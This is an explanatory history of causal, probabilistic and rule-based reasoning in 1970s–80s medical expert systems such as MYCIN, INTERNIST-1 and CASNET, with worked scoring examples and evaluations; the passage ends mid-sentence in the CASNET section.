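# Causal models of disease in early medical expert systems, and why they were hard to scale

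## Computer diagnosis before causal models

A medical expert system is a computer program that uses facts about a patient to propose a diagnosis or treatment, drawing on medical knowledge its builders got largely from specialists. Researchers at a handful of American universities built the first ones in the early 1970s. Most of these programs stored which symptoms and test results go with which diseases. A few also stored how a disease produces its effects in the body, so they could work out how two or three interacting disorders would appear in a patient. Such a description, which links abnormal conditions by cause and effect, is called a causal model. Physicians reason about causes in hard cases, and many researchers expected causal models to extend computer diagnosis from small specialties to medicine as a whole. But the causal programs stayed in narrow areas, such as glaucoma and disorders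 of the blood's salts and acidity, while the wider field turned to probabilities and later to learning from data.

### From findings to diseases

Diagnosis starts from findings, which are the symptoms, examination signs, laboratory values and items of history that a clinician observes about a patient. The clinician uses the first few findings to form some idea of what may be wrong, then asks more questions, examines the patient and orders tests until the diagnosis is firm enough to act on.

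Diagnosis is harder than looking up symptoms in a list. Tests cost money and some carry risk, so the order of questions matters. Treatment often begins before the diagnosis is settled, and the patient's response to a drug is then also a finding. Many patients have more than one disease, and a correct diagnosis must then name all of them.

### Flow charts and Bayes's rule

The simplest way to put diagnosis into a computer is a flow chart. Each box holds a question, and the answer determines which box comes next, until the path ends in a diagnosis or an instruction. Flow charts suited small, well-understood problems. One of the best known, Howard Bleich's 1969 program for disorders of acidity and salt balance, combined yes-or-no branching with formulas for the underlying biochemistry. But the writer of a flow chart has to foresee every path. If an unforeseen second disease changes the answer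 to a question, the program follows the wrong branch.

The main alternative was statistical. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a disease once a finding is known. It needs three numbers: how common the disease is, how often the finding occurs in people who have the disease, and how often it occurs in people who do not. Writing D for the disease and F for the finding,

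$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose a disease is present in 1% of patients, and a finding occurs in 90% of those with the disease and in 10% of the rest. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of these show the finding. Of the other 9,900, 990 also show it. So 90 of the 1,080 patients with the finding have the disease, or about 8%. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the 90% and forget that the disease is rare. A program always includes the disease's rarity in the calculation, which was an attraction of the method.

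The easy way to add another finding is to apply the rule again, starting from 8% instead of 1%. If the second finding has the same frequencies as the first, the probability rises to 45%, and a third such finding raises it to 88%. This arithmetic is correct only if, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it, the presence of one finding does not change the chance of the others. Medical findings often fail to meet this condition. For example, swollen ankles and sudden weight gain may both come from the same retained water. If the two always occur together, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 8%, but a program that assumes independence counts the same evidence twice and reports 45%.

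One can avoid assuming that findings are independent by recording how often each combination of findings occurs in each disease. Twenty yes-or-no findings have 1,048,576 (2^20) possible combinations, and the table needs an entry for each combination in each disease. Records of 10,000 patients with one disease would cover fewer than 1% of that disease's entries. Assuming independence reduces the requirement to 20 numbers per disease. Szolovits and Pauker recalled in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that, as they saw it in 1978, a full account of the dependences required a vast number of estimates even for a small problem, while assuming independence everywhere "was clearly wrong". The usual form of the method also assumed that each patient had exactly one of the listed diseases.

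Simple Bayesian programs could do well where the diseases were few and good records existed. The standard example was the program that F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds built for acute abdominal pain. But Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, judged that flow charts, Boolean algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis had little or no practical value outside extremely narrow clinical fields. Kulikowski, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, came to a similar view in the survey *Artificial Intelligence Methods and Systems for Medical Consultation*. Some 2,000 articles had appeared in about twenty years, and automated reading of electrocardiograms was in routine use, but remarkably few other systems had got beyond a prototype.

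Kulikowski also complained that the statistical programs were black boxes. They turned a patient's findings into a score, which was the only basis for ranking one disease above another, so a doctor who disagreed had no reasoning to dispute. Databases that only retrieved similar past patients, such as ARAMIS for rheumatic disease at Stanford, met less resistance, in part because they left all the interpretation to the physician.

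### The turn to expert clinicians

Hopes for the computer were nonetheless high. In *Medicine and the Computer*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the Tufts University physician William Schwartz (1970) forecast that by 2000 computing would add to, and in some cases largely replace, the physician's intellectual functions. He did not specify what kind of program would do this.

Anthony Gorry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program in the 1960s that used Bayes's rule to choose which question to ask next. By the early 1970s he had rejected both flow charts and simple probability as a basis for broad diagnosis, and he argued for programs that contained what experienced doctors know. There were encouraging results in other fields, where programs containing specialists' knowledge had reached expert level in symbolic mathematics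 and in working out the structure of chemical compounds, both hard tasks with clear limits.

Researchers began to study how good doctors work. Gorry and the Tufts physician Jerome Kassirer had clinicians question a simulated patient and say aloud what they were thinking. Arthur Elstein's group at Michigan State University ran similar studies with actors as patients. The doctors formed a few hypotheses within minutes, from very little information, and chose their next questions to test them, rather than collecting all the facts and then calculating. This describes competent behaviour fairly well, but it is not enough to build a program from, because it does not explain what knowledge brings the right hypothesis to mind.

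Four groups did most of the early work.

| Group | Leading members | Early program | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen | MYCIN, 1972–1976 | Bacterial infections |
| MIT and Tufts | Anthony Gorry, William Schwartz, Stephen Pauker, Jerome Kassirer, Peter Szolovits | Present Illness Program, published 1976 | Kidney disease and swelling |
| Rutgers | Casimir Kulikowski, Sholom Weiss, Saul Amarel | CASNET, early to mid-1970s | Glaucoma |
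| Pittsburgh | Harry Pople, Jack Myers, Randolph Miller | INTERNIST-1, from about 1974 | Internal medicine |

The research groups were in close touch. From about 1974 the US National Institutes of Health paid for a shared computer at Stanford, SUMEX-AIM (Stanford University Medical Experimental Computer for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine), which researchers elsewhere could use over early computer networks. Few medical schools then had a machine able to run such programs, so the shared computer let a group in one city try out another group's work.

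### MYCIN: rules with certainty factors

MYCIN advised on the choice of antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge base consisted of several hundred if-then rules. A typical rule was roughly "if a bacterium takes up the Gram stain, is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus." The program worked backwards from the goal of recommending treatment for any organism that needed it. It searched for rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. When no rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the physician for it.

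Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expressed an expert's confidence in the conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the program combined them as

$$a + b(1 - a)$$

With factors of 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The order of the rules does not matter, and the total never exceeds 1. MYCIN accepted a conclusion when its factor exceeded a threshold. The scheme meant the builders did not have to estimate a million joint frequencies, but its formula treats the two rules as separate evidence. If both respond to the same underlying fact, the program counts that fact twice, much as the Bayesian programs did with the retained water. Szolovits and Pauker called the system idiosyncratic, and its designers had to revise it when it gave poor results.

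When a patient might have two infections, MYCIN recommended treatment for both. It often did not matter whether the patient had both infections or only one that looked like either, because leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far more dangerous than giving an unnecessary antibiotic. This approach is sound for infections, but it does not carry over to fields where the treatment for one suspected disease would harm a patient who has the other.

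Rule-based programs also became harder to extend as they grew. Although each rule looks self-contained, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits pointed out that its author must anticipate how it will interact with every other rule, and that new rules often disturbed old ones in ways that were hard to repair. By 1987 nearly all the successes of rule-based programs were outside medicine, in jobs like tracing faults in telephone lines and configuring computers, where the range of problems was limited and a mistake was tolerable.

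### The Present Illness Program: matching stored descriptions

The MIT and Tufts group stayed closer to what they had seen doctors do. Their Present Illness Program, or PIP, took the history of a patient's current complaint, typically swelling from retained fluid. Its description of each disorder listed the findings to expect, a few findings strong enough to bring the disorder into consideration, conditions that would confirm it or rule it out, and links to related disorders. When a patient had one of the strong findings, PIP scored the disorder on how well the patient fitted its description and what share of the patient's findings it could explain. PIP then asked questions that would help decide among the leading candidates.

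This worked tolerably for a patient with one disease but less well for a patient with two, because PIP treated all disorders as competing explanations for all the findings unless its knowledge base linked them. If a patient had heart failure and an unrelated kidney infection, for example, heart failure would explain the breathlessness and swollen legs, but PIP would lower heart failure's score for leaving the fever unexplained. The infection would explain the fever, but PIP would lower its score for leaving the swollen legs unexplained. Pauker, who had helped to build PIP, wrote with Szolovits that the program tended to produce many such alternative explanations, each centred on a disorder that was probably present, without indicating that some of them belonged together.

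INTERNIST-1 divided the findings among competing sets of diseases, and CASNET avoided the problem by covering only one disease.

### Statistical, associational and causal knowledge

The kind of knowledge behind these programs' arithmetic matters more for what followed than the differences in the arithmetic itself. Low blood potassium in a patient with severe diarrhoea illustrates this.

Statistical knowledge comes from counting cases. Suppose that 120 of 200 patients with severe diarrhoea had low potassium, compared with 20 of 200 patients without severe diarrhoea. These frequencies can be used directly in Bayes's rule. They apply to the patients who were counted, and perhaps to similar patients, but they don't show why the two groups differ.

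Associational knowledge records that two conditions often occur together, such as severe diarrhoea and low potassium, but not how one produces the other. An expert can supply the link and estimate its strength without using patient records, and most of the knowledge in MYCIN and PIP came from experts in this way.

Causal knowledge explains how a disease produces its findings. Fluid from the bowel contains potassium, so a patient with severe diarrhoea loses more potassium than they eat. The body's stores run down, and the concentration in the blood falls. The depleted stores are a pathophysiological state, an abnormal condition inside the body that the disease causes and that leads to the findings.

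For diarrhoea alone, all three lead to the same diagnosis, and the causal version takes the most work to write down. If the patient also has kidney failure, the measured potassium may be high, low or normal. Healthy kidneys clear most of the potassium a person eats, so kidney failure tends to raise the level in the blood while diarrhoea lowers it. Szolovits and Pauker used a similar pair of diseases, one raising and one lowering the blood level of an ion, to show where associations fail. A normal potassium level is to be expected in this patient, but it would be odd to record it as a sign of either diarrhoea or kidney failure.

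A statistical program would need records of enough patients with both disorders. An associational program would need a separate entry for the pair, and a field with 500 diseases has 124,750 pairs, not counting combinations of three or the effects of treatment. A causal program can in principle derive the joint effect from two descriptions that its builders wrote separately, but it needs to know the size of each effect as well as the links between causes and effects. Here one disorder lowers the patient's potassium and the other raises it, so the outcome depends on how much potassium the bowel is losing and how much the kidneys are retaining.

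## Diagnosis from disease profiles, and the case for mechanisms

INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh group's program for the whole of internal medicine, relied mostly on associations between diseases and findings, and it did very well on hard cases for such a simple method. Its builders also published an account of its mistakes and concluded that a diagnostic program needs some knowledge of how diseases produce their findings.

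### What a disease profile contained

By 1982 INTERNIST-1's knowledge base held more than 500 disease profiles and a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. A disease profile lists the findings that physicians have reported in one disease, with numbers for how often each occurs and how strongly it suggests the disease. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) includes the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking. The profile has more than 70 entries, ranging from the patient's age and drinking history to the look of liver tissue under a microscope.

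Each entry has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rates how strongly a physician who sees the finding should suspect this disease as its cause. A 0 means the finding is too common to point to any disease, a 3 means this disease is its most common cause, and a 5 means no other disease causes it. The frequency, from 1 (very few) to 5 (practically all), estimates how many patients with the disease have the finding.

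The two numbers can differ widely. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients with the disease have it, but its evoking strength is 0 because it also occurs in many other illnesses.

A third number, the import, depends on the finding but not on the disease. It measures how important it is to explain the finding. A physician can ignore a finding of import 1, which is common in healthy people, but some diagnosis must explain a finding of import 5.

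Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, compared the evoking strength to the probability of the disease given the finding, and the frequency to the probability of the finding given the disease. The Pittsburgh group estimated both instead of using Bayes's rule to calculate one from the other. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalled that Myers and other senior clinicians supplied most of the evoking strengths, while the frequencies came from published reports of patients.

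The knowledge base contained some causal knowledge along with its associations. It included about 2,600 links between diseases, some of which recorded that one disease causes another or makes it more likely. It also had profiles for a few important pathophysiological states, such as heart failure, which the program treated as diseases. But most profiles linked a disease directly to its findings, with no intermediate states.

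### Scoring a disease

When a physician typed in a patient's findings, the program scored every disease whose profile contained at least one of them. A disease gained points for the findings it could explain. It lost points for findings on its profile that the patient did not have, and for findings the patient had that were not on its profile.

| Number in the knowledge base | Evoking strength: finding present and on the profile | Frequency: finding on the profile but absent | Import: finding present but not on the profile |
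|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The points roughly double at each step. Pople explained that the builders wanted two findings of evoking strength 4 to count as much as one of strength 5, and two of strength 3 as much as one of strength 4.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, spider angiomata (small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin) and Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in the liver cells, visible in a biopsy). The patient's appetite is normal. There is also one finding of import 4 that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain. The score for alcoholic hepatitis is then:

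| Finding | In this patient | Number used | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | Present | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Spider angiomata | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Mallory bodies | Present | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Loss of appetite | Absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| A finding not on the profile | Present | Import 4 | −20 |
| Total | | | −1 |

The program compared this total of −1 only with the scores of other diseases that might explain the same findings, so the negative number was not in itself evidence against the disease. If the highest-scoring of these other diseases had −91 or lower, the program would diagnose alcoholic hepatitis.

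### Separating competing from coexisting diseases

The program therefore had to work out which diseases were competing with each other. Its builders first hoped to use a fixed classification, in which all infections of the liver cells, for instance, would compete with one another. This failed because many diseases belong in several categories. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, is both an infection of the liver cells and a disease of the lymph nodes.

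They replaced the classification with a rule that the program applied afresh to each patient. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them explains alone. Writing U(A) for the findings that disease A leaves unexplained, A and B compete when

$$U(A) \subseteq U(B) \quad \text{or} \quad U(B) \subseteq U(A)$$

If neither condition holds, each disease explains something that the other does not, and the patient may have both.

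In a patient with heart failure and an unrelated kidney infection, the Present Illness Program lowered each disease's score for the findings caused by the other. Under the Pittsburgh rule, the two diseases do not compete, because heart failure explains the swollen legs and the infection explains the fever. INTERNIST-1 also subtracted points from heart failure for the unexplained fever, but it subtracted the same number from every competitor that left the fever unexplained, so the gap between their scores did not change.

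The program took the disease with the highest score and gathered its competitors. If there were none, it accepted the disease at once. Otherwise it accepted the leader when it was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest competitor, a margin slightly larger than the 80 points for a finding that only one disease produces. When the gap was smaller, the program asked questions:

- With the runner-up 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings that would strongly suggest the leader.
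- With two to four diseases within 45 points of the top, it looked for answers that would spread their scores.
- With five or more that close, it asked about findings that were common in these diseases, expecting that some would be absent and would eliminate a few candidates.

It asked all the helpful questions about history and physical examination before asking about laboratory tests, and left the expensive or risky tests until last.

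Once it had accepted a disease, the program removed the findings on that disease's profile and started again with what was left. Diseases with a link to the accepted one received a bonus of 20 points times the frequency number on the link. For example, alcoholic hepatitis has a link of frequency 2 to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, so accepting the hepatitis gave the encephalopathy 40 points. The program stopped when only findings of import 1 or 2 remained.

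Miller and colleagues printed a full session for a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver, fluid in the abdomen, a flapping tremor of the hands and high blood ammonia. The program first narrowed the choice to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It asked about cholesterol, fatty deposits in the skin and abnormal red blood cells, then chose the hepatitis. Once it had explained the jaundice and most of the liver tests, it diagnosed the fluid in the abdomen and then hepatic encephalopathy, which accounted for the tremor and the ammonia. Both had received bonus points as complications of the hepatitis.

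Judging a disease against its competitors probably worked better than requiring a fixed score. Sherman (1981), in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*, wrote versions of INTERNIST-1 and the Present Illness Program, gave them the same knowledge base and ran them on the same 35 cases. In the results Pople quoted, the INTERNIST method found the right syndrome in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in the other. The Present Illness Program's method, which accepted any disease above a set score, found the right syndrome in 30, reached no conclusion in four and named a wrong syndrome in two, one of them alongside the right one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the fixed score does seem to explain three of the four inconclusive cases, in which the right syndrome was well ahead of the others but below the required score.

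Because INTERNIST-1 worked through one group of competing diagnoses at a time, it never evaluated the patient's condition as a whole. In complicated cases it often began with an unsuitable group of diseases and spent a long time on it. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis when later findings contradicted it.

### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on case records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as exercises. In each one, an invited physician, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case from the written findings before a pathologist gives the answer. The group chose cases from 1969 because it had used none from that year to develop the program, and it did not change the knowledge base during the test.

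The evaluation included only 19 of the 42 cases considered, those in which every major diagnosis was already in the knowledge base. The knowledge base covered an estimated 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, a case with three major diagnoses has a 42% chance (0.75³) of being fully covered, close to the 45% of cases included.

The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A definitive answer was a conclusion that the patient had the disease, while a tentative one put the disease first on a list that remained open.

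| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diseases named | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the hospital's clinicians found 28 (65%) and the discussants found 35 (81%). The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed.

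This is a good result for a program that adds and subtracts points, but the choice of cases helped it. Each of the 23 rejected cases contained at least one diagnosis that the program could not have made. Miller and colleagues reported that the missing diseases were no rarer or more complex than the rest, so excluding those cases did not make the remaining ones easier for the doctors. A physician using the program could not be sure that it covered a patient's diseases. If it found 58% of the diagnoses it contained and none of the others, its success rate over all cases of this kind would be about 41 to 44%. Nineteen cases are also too few to tell whether it was really worse than the clinicians, who found only three more diagnoses. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for use with patients.

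They also traced the program's errors to their sources:

| Source of error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| **Knowledge base** | |
| Missing entries | A profile lacked a finding, or the vocabulary had no term for it |
| Wrong entries | An evoking strength, frequency or import was incorrect |
| No anatomy | The program could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis |
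| No degrees of severity | The program did not take proper account of how low a patient's potassium was |
| **Reasoning procedure** | |
| No sense of time | The program treated all findings as one list, whatever order they had appeared in |
| Scoring | The points favoured the wrong disease |
| No overview | The program dealt with one group of competing diseases at a time |
| Wrong attribution | The program let a diagnosis explain a finding that it had not caused |

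Miller later used appendicitis to illustrate that the program could not represent how symptoms develop over time. The pain typically starts around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen some hours later, before a fever develops. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. The program could record the difference between these two patients only by labelling the abdominal pain "acute" or "chronic".

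### Findings credited to the wrong cause

Wrong attribution was the program's greatest failing in the test, with six instances. In one case, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy in a patient who also had low blood potassium. Low potassium was on the disease's profile, so the program marked it as explained and removed it. But it was on the profile because it helps bring on the encephalopathy. Something else must have caused the low potassium, such as diarrhoea or a drug that increases urine flow, and the program should have searched for that cause. It could not, because a profile listed a disease's causes and effects together without distinguishing them.

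Pople described a similar mistake that arises even when every finding on the profile is a consequence of the disease. Portal hypertension is high pressure in the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver. It can produce varices, swollen veins in the gullet, which may burst and make the patient vomit blood. Its profile listed both varices and vomited blood, so if a patient with portal hypertension vomited blood, the program would attribute the blood to that disease even if the patient had no varices. This could raise the score of a wrong diagnosis. It could also stop the program from looking for a second diagnosis, such as a bleeding ulcer, because no bleeding was left to explain.

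Adding up points caused a different problem when several findings had the same origin. Szolovits and Pauker thought INTERNIST-1's scores somewhat resembled log odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. If findings are independent in the sense that Bayes's rule requires, each one multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

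$$\log\frac{P(D \mid F_1,F_2)}{P(\text{not } D \mid F_1,F_2)} = \log\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} + \log\frac{P(F_1 \mid D)}{P(F_1 \mid \text{not } D)} + \log\frac{P(F_2 \mid D)}{P(F_2 \mid \text{not } D)}$$

So a program that adds up a separate number for each finding makes much the same assumption as the simple Bayesian programs, even if its builders weren't thinking about probabilities.

Miller and colleagues gave the example of bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. When its water-soluble form builds up in the blood, it usually spills into the urine as well. The alcoholic hepatitis profile lists bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine separately, each with an evoking strength of 2. If a patient has both, the disease scores 20 points for a single abnormality. Jaundice and dark urine, which usually have the same origin in such a patient, add another 4 points each.

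Every disease that raises bilirubin gains points from this, but some gain more than others. Suppose the more common of two diseases has an evoking strength of 3 for both tests, and the less common one has a strength of 1 for both. The blood test puts the more common disease 16 points ahead. The urine test adds another 16, even though its result was to be expected from the blood test. Miller and colleagues noted that the program therefore gave too much weight to the most common explanation for a set of findings.

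They proposed to deal with both problems by putting pathophysiological states between diseases and findings. A disease's profile would list the states it causes, and each state would have its own findings. The program would determine whether each state was present, and a disease could explain a finding only through a confirmed state. Vomited blood would then count towards portal hypertension only in a patient with varices. A single state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", would account for the bilirubin in both blood and urine, and a disease that caused this state would receive points for it only once. Factors that make a disease more likely would go on a separate list, so hepatic encephalopathy could no longer explain low potassium.

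The proposal was the plan for a successor, CADUCEUS. Pople already knew its drawback from an earlier program he had abandoned, which searched a detailed network of causes. A program needs the intermediate states between a disease and a finding to check that the disease accounts for the finding. But the more of these states there are, the harder it is to detect that one disease could explain several findings at once.

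### The argument from interacting diseases

Intermediate states would help a program to credit each finding to the right cause, but they would not tell it what to expect when two causes affect the same finding. This is the basis of a more ambitious argument for causal models, which Szolovits and Pauker set out in 1993:

1. Diseases, and the treatments that patients receive for them, change one another's findings.
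2. Associations need an entry for each combination, and a broad field has too many.
3. Mechanisms can generate the combined findings.
4. Hard cases often involve such combinations, so a program for hard cases needs mechanisms.

The patient with severe diarrhoea and kidney failure could have normal potassium because the two diseases' effects cancel. Suppose INTERNIST-1's profile of the bowel disease gives low potassium a frequency of 4, and its profile of kidney failure gives high potassium the same frequency. The program would then subtract 15 points from each disease because the expected finding is absent, so the normal potassium that the diseases produced together would count as evidence against both.

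A causal model can avoid this if it includes the size of each disease's effect. Suppose the potassium would be 4.2 millimoles per litre without either disease, the diarrhoea alone would lower it by 1.0, and the kidney failure alone would raise it by 0.9. If the effects add up, the model predicts 4.1, which is normal. A reading of 5.5 would mean that the kidney failure was having a larger effect than assumed, or the diarrhoea a smaller one. Szolovits and Pauker observed that the measurement in such a patient indicates only the relative severity of the two disorders.

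#### How often diseases and treatments interact

The argument matters little in practice if such patients are rare. The 19 cases of 1982 averaged more than two major diagnoses each, but several diagnoses in one patient need not be independent diseases. In the woman with chronic active hepatitis, one disease had led to the other two conditions.

Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024), in *Hickam's Dictum*, examined the old medical saying that a patient "can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". According to Newswise, their review of case reports found that a second diagnosis was usually a consequence of the first, something the patient already had, or a symptomless condition that doctors found by chance. Cases of two independent diseases that both caused symptoms were rare. The Hospitalist reported that the researchers also found a unifying final diagnosis in all 220 cases they examined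 from 2017 to 2023, many of them published in the same hospital series that the Pittsburgh group had used. Published cases are a biased sample, since journals probably prefer puzzles with one satisfying answer, but people tested these programs on hard cases of this kind.

In ordinary practice, however, most conditions that occur together do so by chance, Soler, Buono and Okkes (2024) concluded in *Comorbidity in primary care*. They checked all 820 pairs of 41 common conditions in the records of family doctors in the Netherlands, Malta and Serbia. In 573 pairs, patients with one condition were significantly more or less likely to have the other in at least one country, but this held in all three countries for only 76 pairs. Their standard for a causal link was strict. They doubted even the long-recognised link between diabetes and heart failure because it was weaker in older patients. A diagnostic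 program must still identify both diseases when they occur together by chance. This is harder only if the diseases affect the same findings, which the study did not examine. A skin infection and an arthritic knee, for example, can occur together without either making the other harder to recognise.

Treatment is a much more common source of interaction. Szolovits and Pauker pointed out that almost any disease a doctor can identify leads to treatment, and that much treatment aims to offset the effects of the disease. For example, a drug that removes fluid reduces the swelling in a patient with heart failure, but may also lower the patient's potassium. Treatment that starts before the diagnosis is settled can also leave a disease partly treated and hard to recognise. Miller observed that the known findings of an untreated illness change very slowly as medical knowledge advances, which made them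 practical to record in a profile. But many of the patients a hospital doctor sees have already had some treatment.

So interactions are common. Typically, one disease has caused another, or a treatment has hidden some signs of disease. The textbook example, in which two independent diseases cancel out each other's effects, is less common.

#### How many combinations need an entry

Five hundred diseases form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three, but a program needs a special entry only for combinations whose findings differ from those of the separate diseases put together. INTERNIST-1 had no entries for combinations, yet it diagnosed many patients who had several diseases. Szolovits and Pauker agreed that it worked well when the findings of the diseases neither overlapped much nor interfered with one another.

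Nobody counted how many pairs of diseases interfere with each other. The 2,600 links in INTERNIST-1 equal about 2% of all pairs, which suggests that its builders considered most pairs unrelated. But two diseases with no link between them may still interfere, for example if both affect the blood's potassium. Treatments also multiply the combinations, because each disease may have several, and a change of dose can change the findings.

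Even 2% of the pairs would mean some 2,500 entries, each describing how two diseases look together. That is a lot of work, but not impossible for a group that had already written 500 profiles. Severity makes the task much harder. A patient with mild diarrhoea and severe kidney failure has a different potassium level from one with severe diarrhoea and mild kidney failure, so each pair would need more than one entry. The case against associations is therefore strongest for findings that vary by degree, such as the levels of salts in the blood, and weak for findings that are either present or absent.

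#### Whether mechanisms can supply the answer

The effect of diarrhoea on potassium depends on the state of the kidneys. Healthy kidneys respond to a loss of potassium from the bowel by excreting less of it in the urine, and failing kidneys cannot adjust as well. The potassium calculation left out this response because it simply added the effects of diarrhoea and kidney failure. To derive the combined effect correctly, a model has to include the response as well as a description of each disease. Szolovits and Pauker, who set out the argument, doubted that reasoning from first principles was practical in most of medicine. For many diseases, nobody knew the mechanism well enough. Where good models existed, as for the circulation of the blood, they needed more detail about the patient than doctors could obtain.

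The 1982 errors also only partly support the conclusion that hard cases need mechanisms. A causal model would be most directly relevant to the six wrong attributions. It would not supply a missing entry in a profile, and links from cause to effect are not enough to represent that the pancreas lies behind the stomach or that one pain came before another. The program could have avoided the potassium error in the patient with encephalopathy without any physiology, using only a record of which of the two conditions leads to the other.

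## Disease as a network of causes: the CASNET glaucoma program

Researchers at Rutgers finished a program that put pathophysiological states between diseases and findings before the Pittsburgh group proposed that design. The program, CASNET (causal-associational network), dealt with glaucoma, a group of eye diseases in which high pressure inside the eye usually damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness. Kulikowski and his first doctoral student, Sholom Weiss, started the work in the early 1970s, and the project ended in 1978. Kulikowski recalled in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)* (2019) that they turned to causal mechanisms because probabilistic reasoning was difficult to explain. Aran Safir, an ophthalmologist at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, suggested trying the idea on glaucoma.

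CASNET's developers did not want to copy a single expert, because other physicians might not accept that expert's logic. From 1975, glaucoma specialists at five medical centres used the program over a computer network, entered their own cases and commented on one another's. When the specialists disagreed, CASNET could print the alternative opinions.

### From a blocked pupil to lost vision

CASNET's description of glaucoma had four layers:

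| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Symptoms, signs and test results | A pressure of 33 millimetres of mercury in the right eye |
| Pathophysiological states | Abnormal conditions inside the eye, linked by cause and effect | Raised pressure |
| Diseases | Patterns of states, usually along a causal pathway | Angle-closure glaucoma |
| Treatments | Drugs and operations, ranked by the severity of disease they suit | Eye drops, then surgery |

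Angle-closure glaucoma shows how a disease can be a pathway. The eye constantly produces a clear fluid behind the iris. The fluid passes through the pupil and drains away at the angle where the iris meets the cornea. In the usual form of the disease, events then go wrong in this order:

1. The lens presses against the back of the iris, so fluid cannot easily get through the pupil.
2. Fluid collects behind the iris and pushes it forward.
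3. The iris covers the drain, which closes the angle.
4. The pressure in the eye rises.
5. The pressure damages the optic nerve, and the hollow at the head of the nerve deepens. Ophthalmologists call this cupping.
6. The patient loses part of the field of vision.

Knowing the pathway helps with treatment as well as diagnosis. A surgeon can make a small hole in the iris to let fluid bypass the blocked pupil. A drug that reduces fluid production lowers the pressure but leaves the block in place.

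Each causal link in CASNET carried a number for how often the first state leads to the second. *A Model-Based Consultation System for the Long-Term Management of Glaucoma* (Weiss, Kulikowski and Safir) gives the example that raised pressure "often" causes loss of visual field, where "often" has the value 0.3. The network could represent that two conditions both raise the pressure, but not how much each one raises it, so it could not have solved the potassium problem of the patient with diarrhoea and kidney failure. ABEL, a later program from MIT, also represented amounts.

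### How the program reached a diagnosis

Weiss, Kulikowski, Saul Amarel and Safir set out the arithmetic in *A Model-Based Method for Computer-Aided Medical Decision-Making* (1978). The version here is slightly simplified.

The program first used the findings to decide which states were present. Each rule from findings to a state had a confidence *q* between −1 and 1. One such rule was that a pressure above 18, together with adhesions between the iris and the drain, made repeated episodes of angle closure probable, at 0.6 to 0.8. If several rules applied to the same state, the program kept the strongest one, whether it was for or against:

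$$CF(s) = q_k, \quad \text{where } |q_k| = \max_i |q_i|$$

It then treated the state as confirmed if CF(s) was above a threshold θ, denied if it was below −θ, and undetermined otherwise.

Keeping only the strongest rule avoids counting the same evidence twice. Two rules of 0.6 combine to 0.84 under MYCIN's formula but stay at 0.6 in CASNET. The CASNET figure is right if both rules respond to the same underlying fact, but too low if they respond to separate pieces of evidence. It also means that weak signs can never confirm a state, however many there are.

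Next, the program passed weights along the causal links. A confirmed state has a weight of 1 and a denied state has a weight of 0. Writing *a*ᵢⱼ for the number on the link from state *i* to state *j*, an undetermined state gets a forward weight from its causes:

$$w(s_j) = \sum_i a_{ij}\, w(s_i)$$

Weights also pass backwards, from a confirmed effect to its possible causes. Each cause gets a share that depends on how common it is and how often it produces the effect, much as in Bayes's rule:

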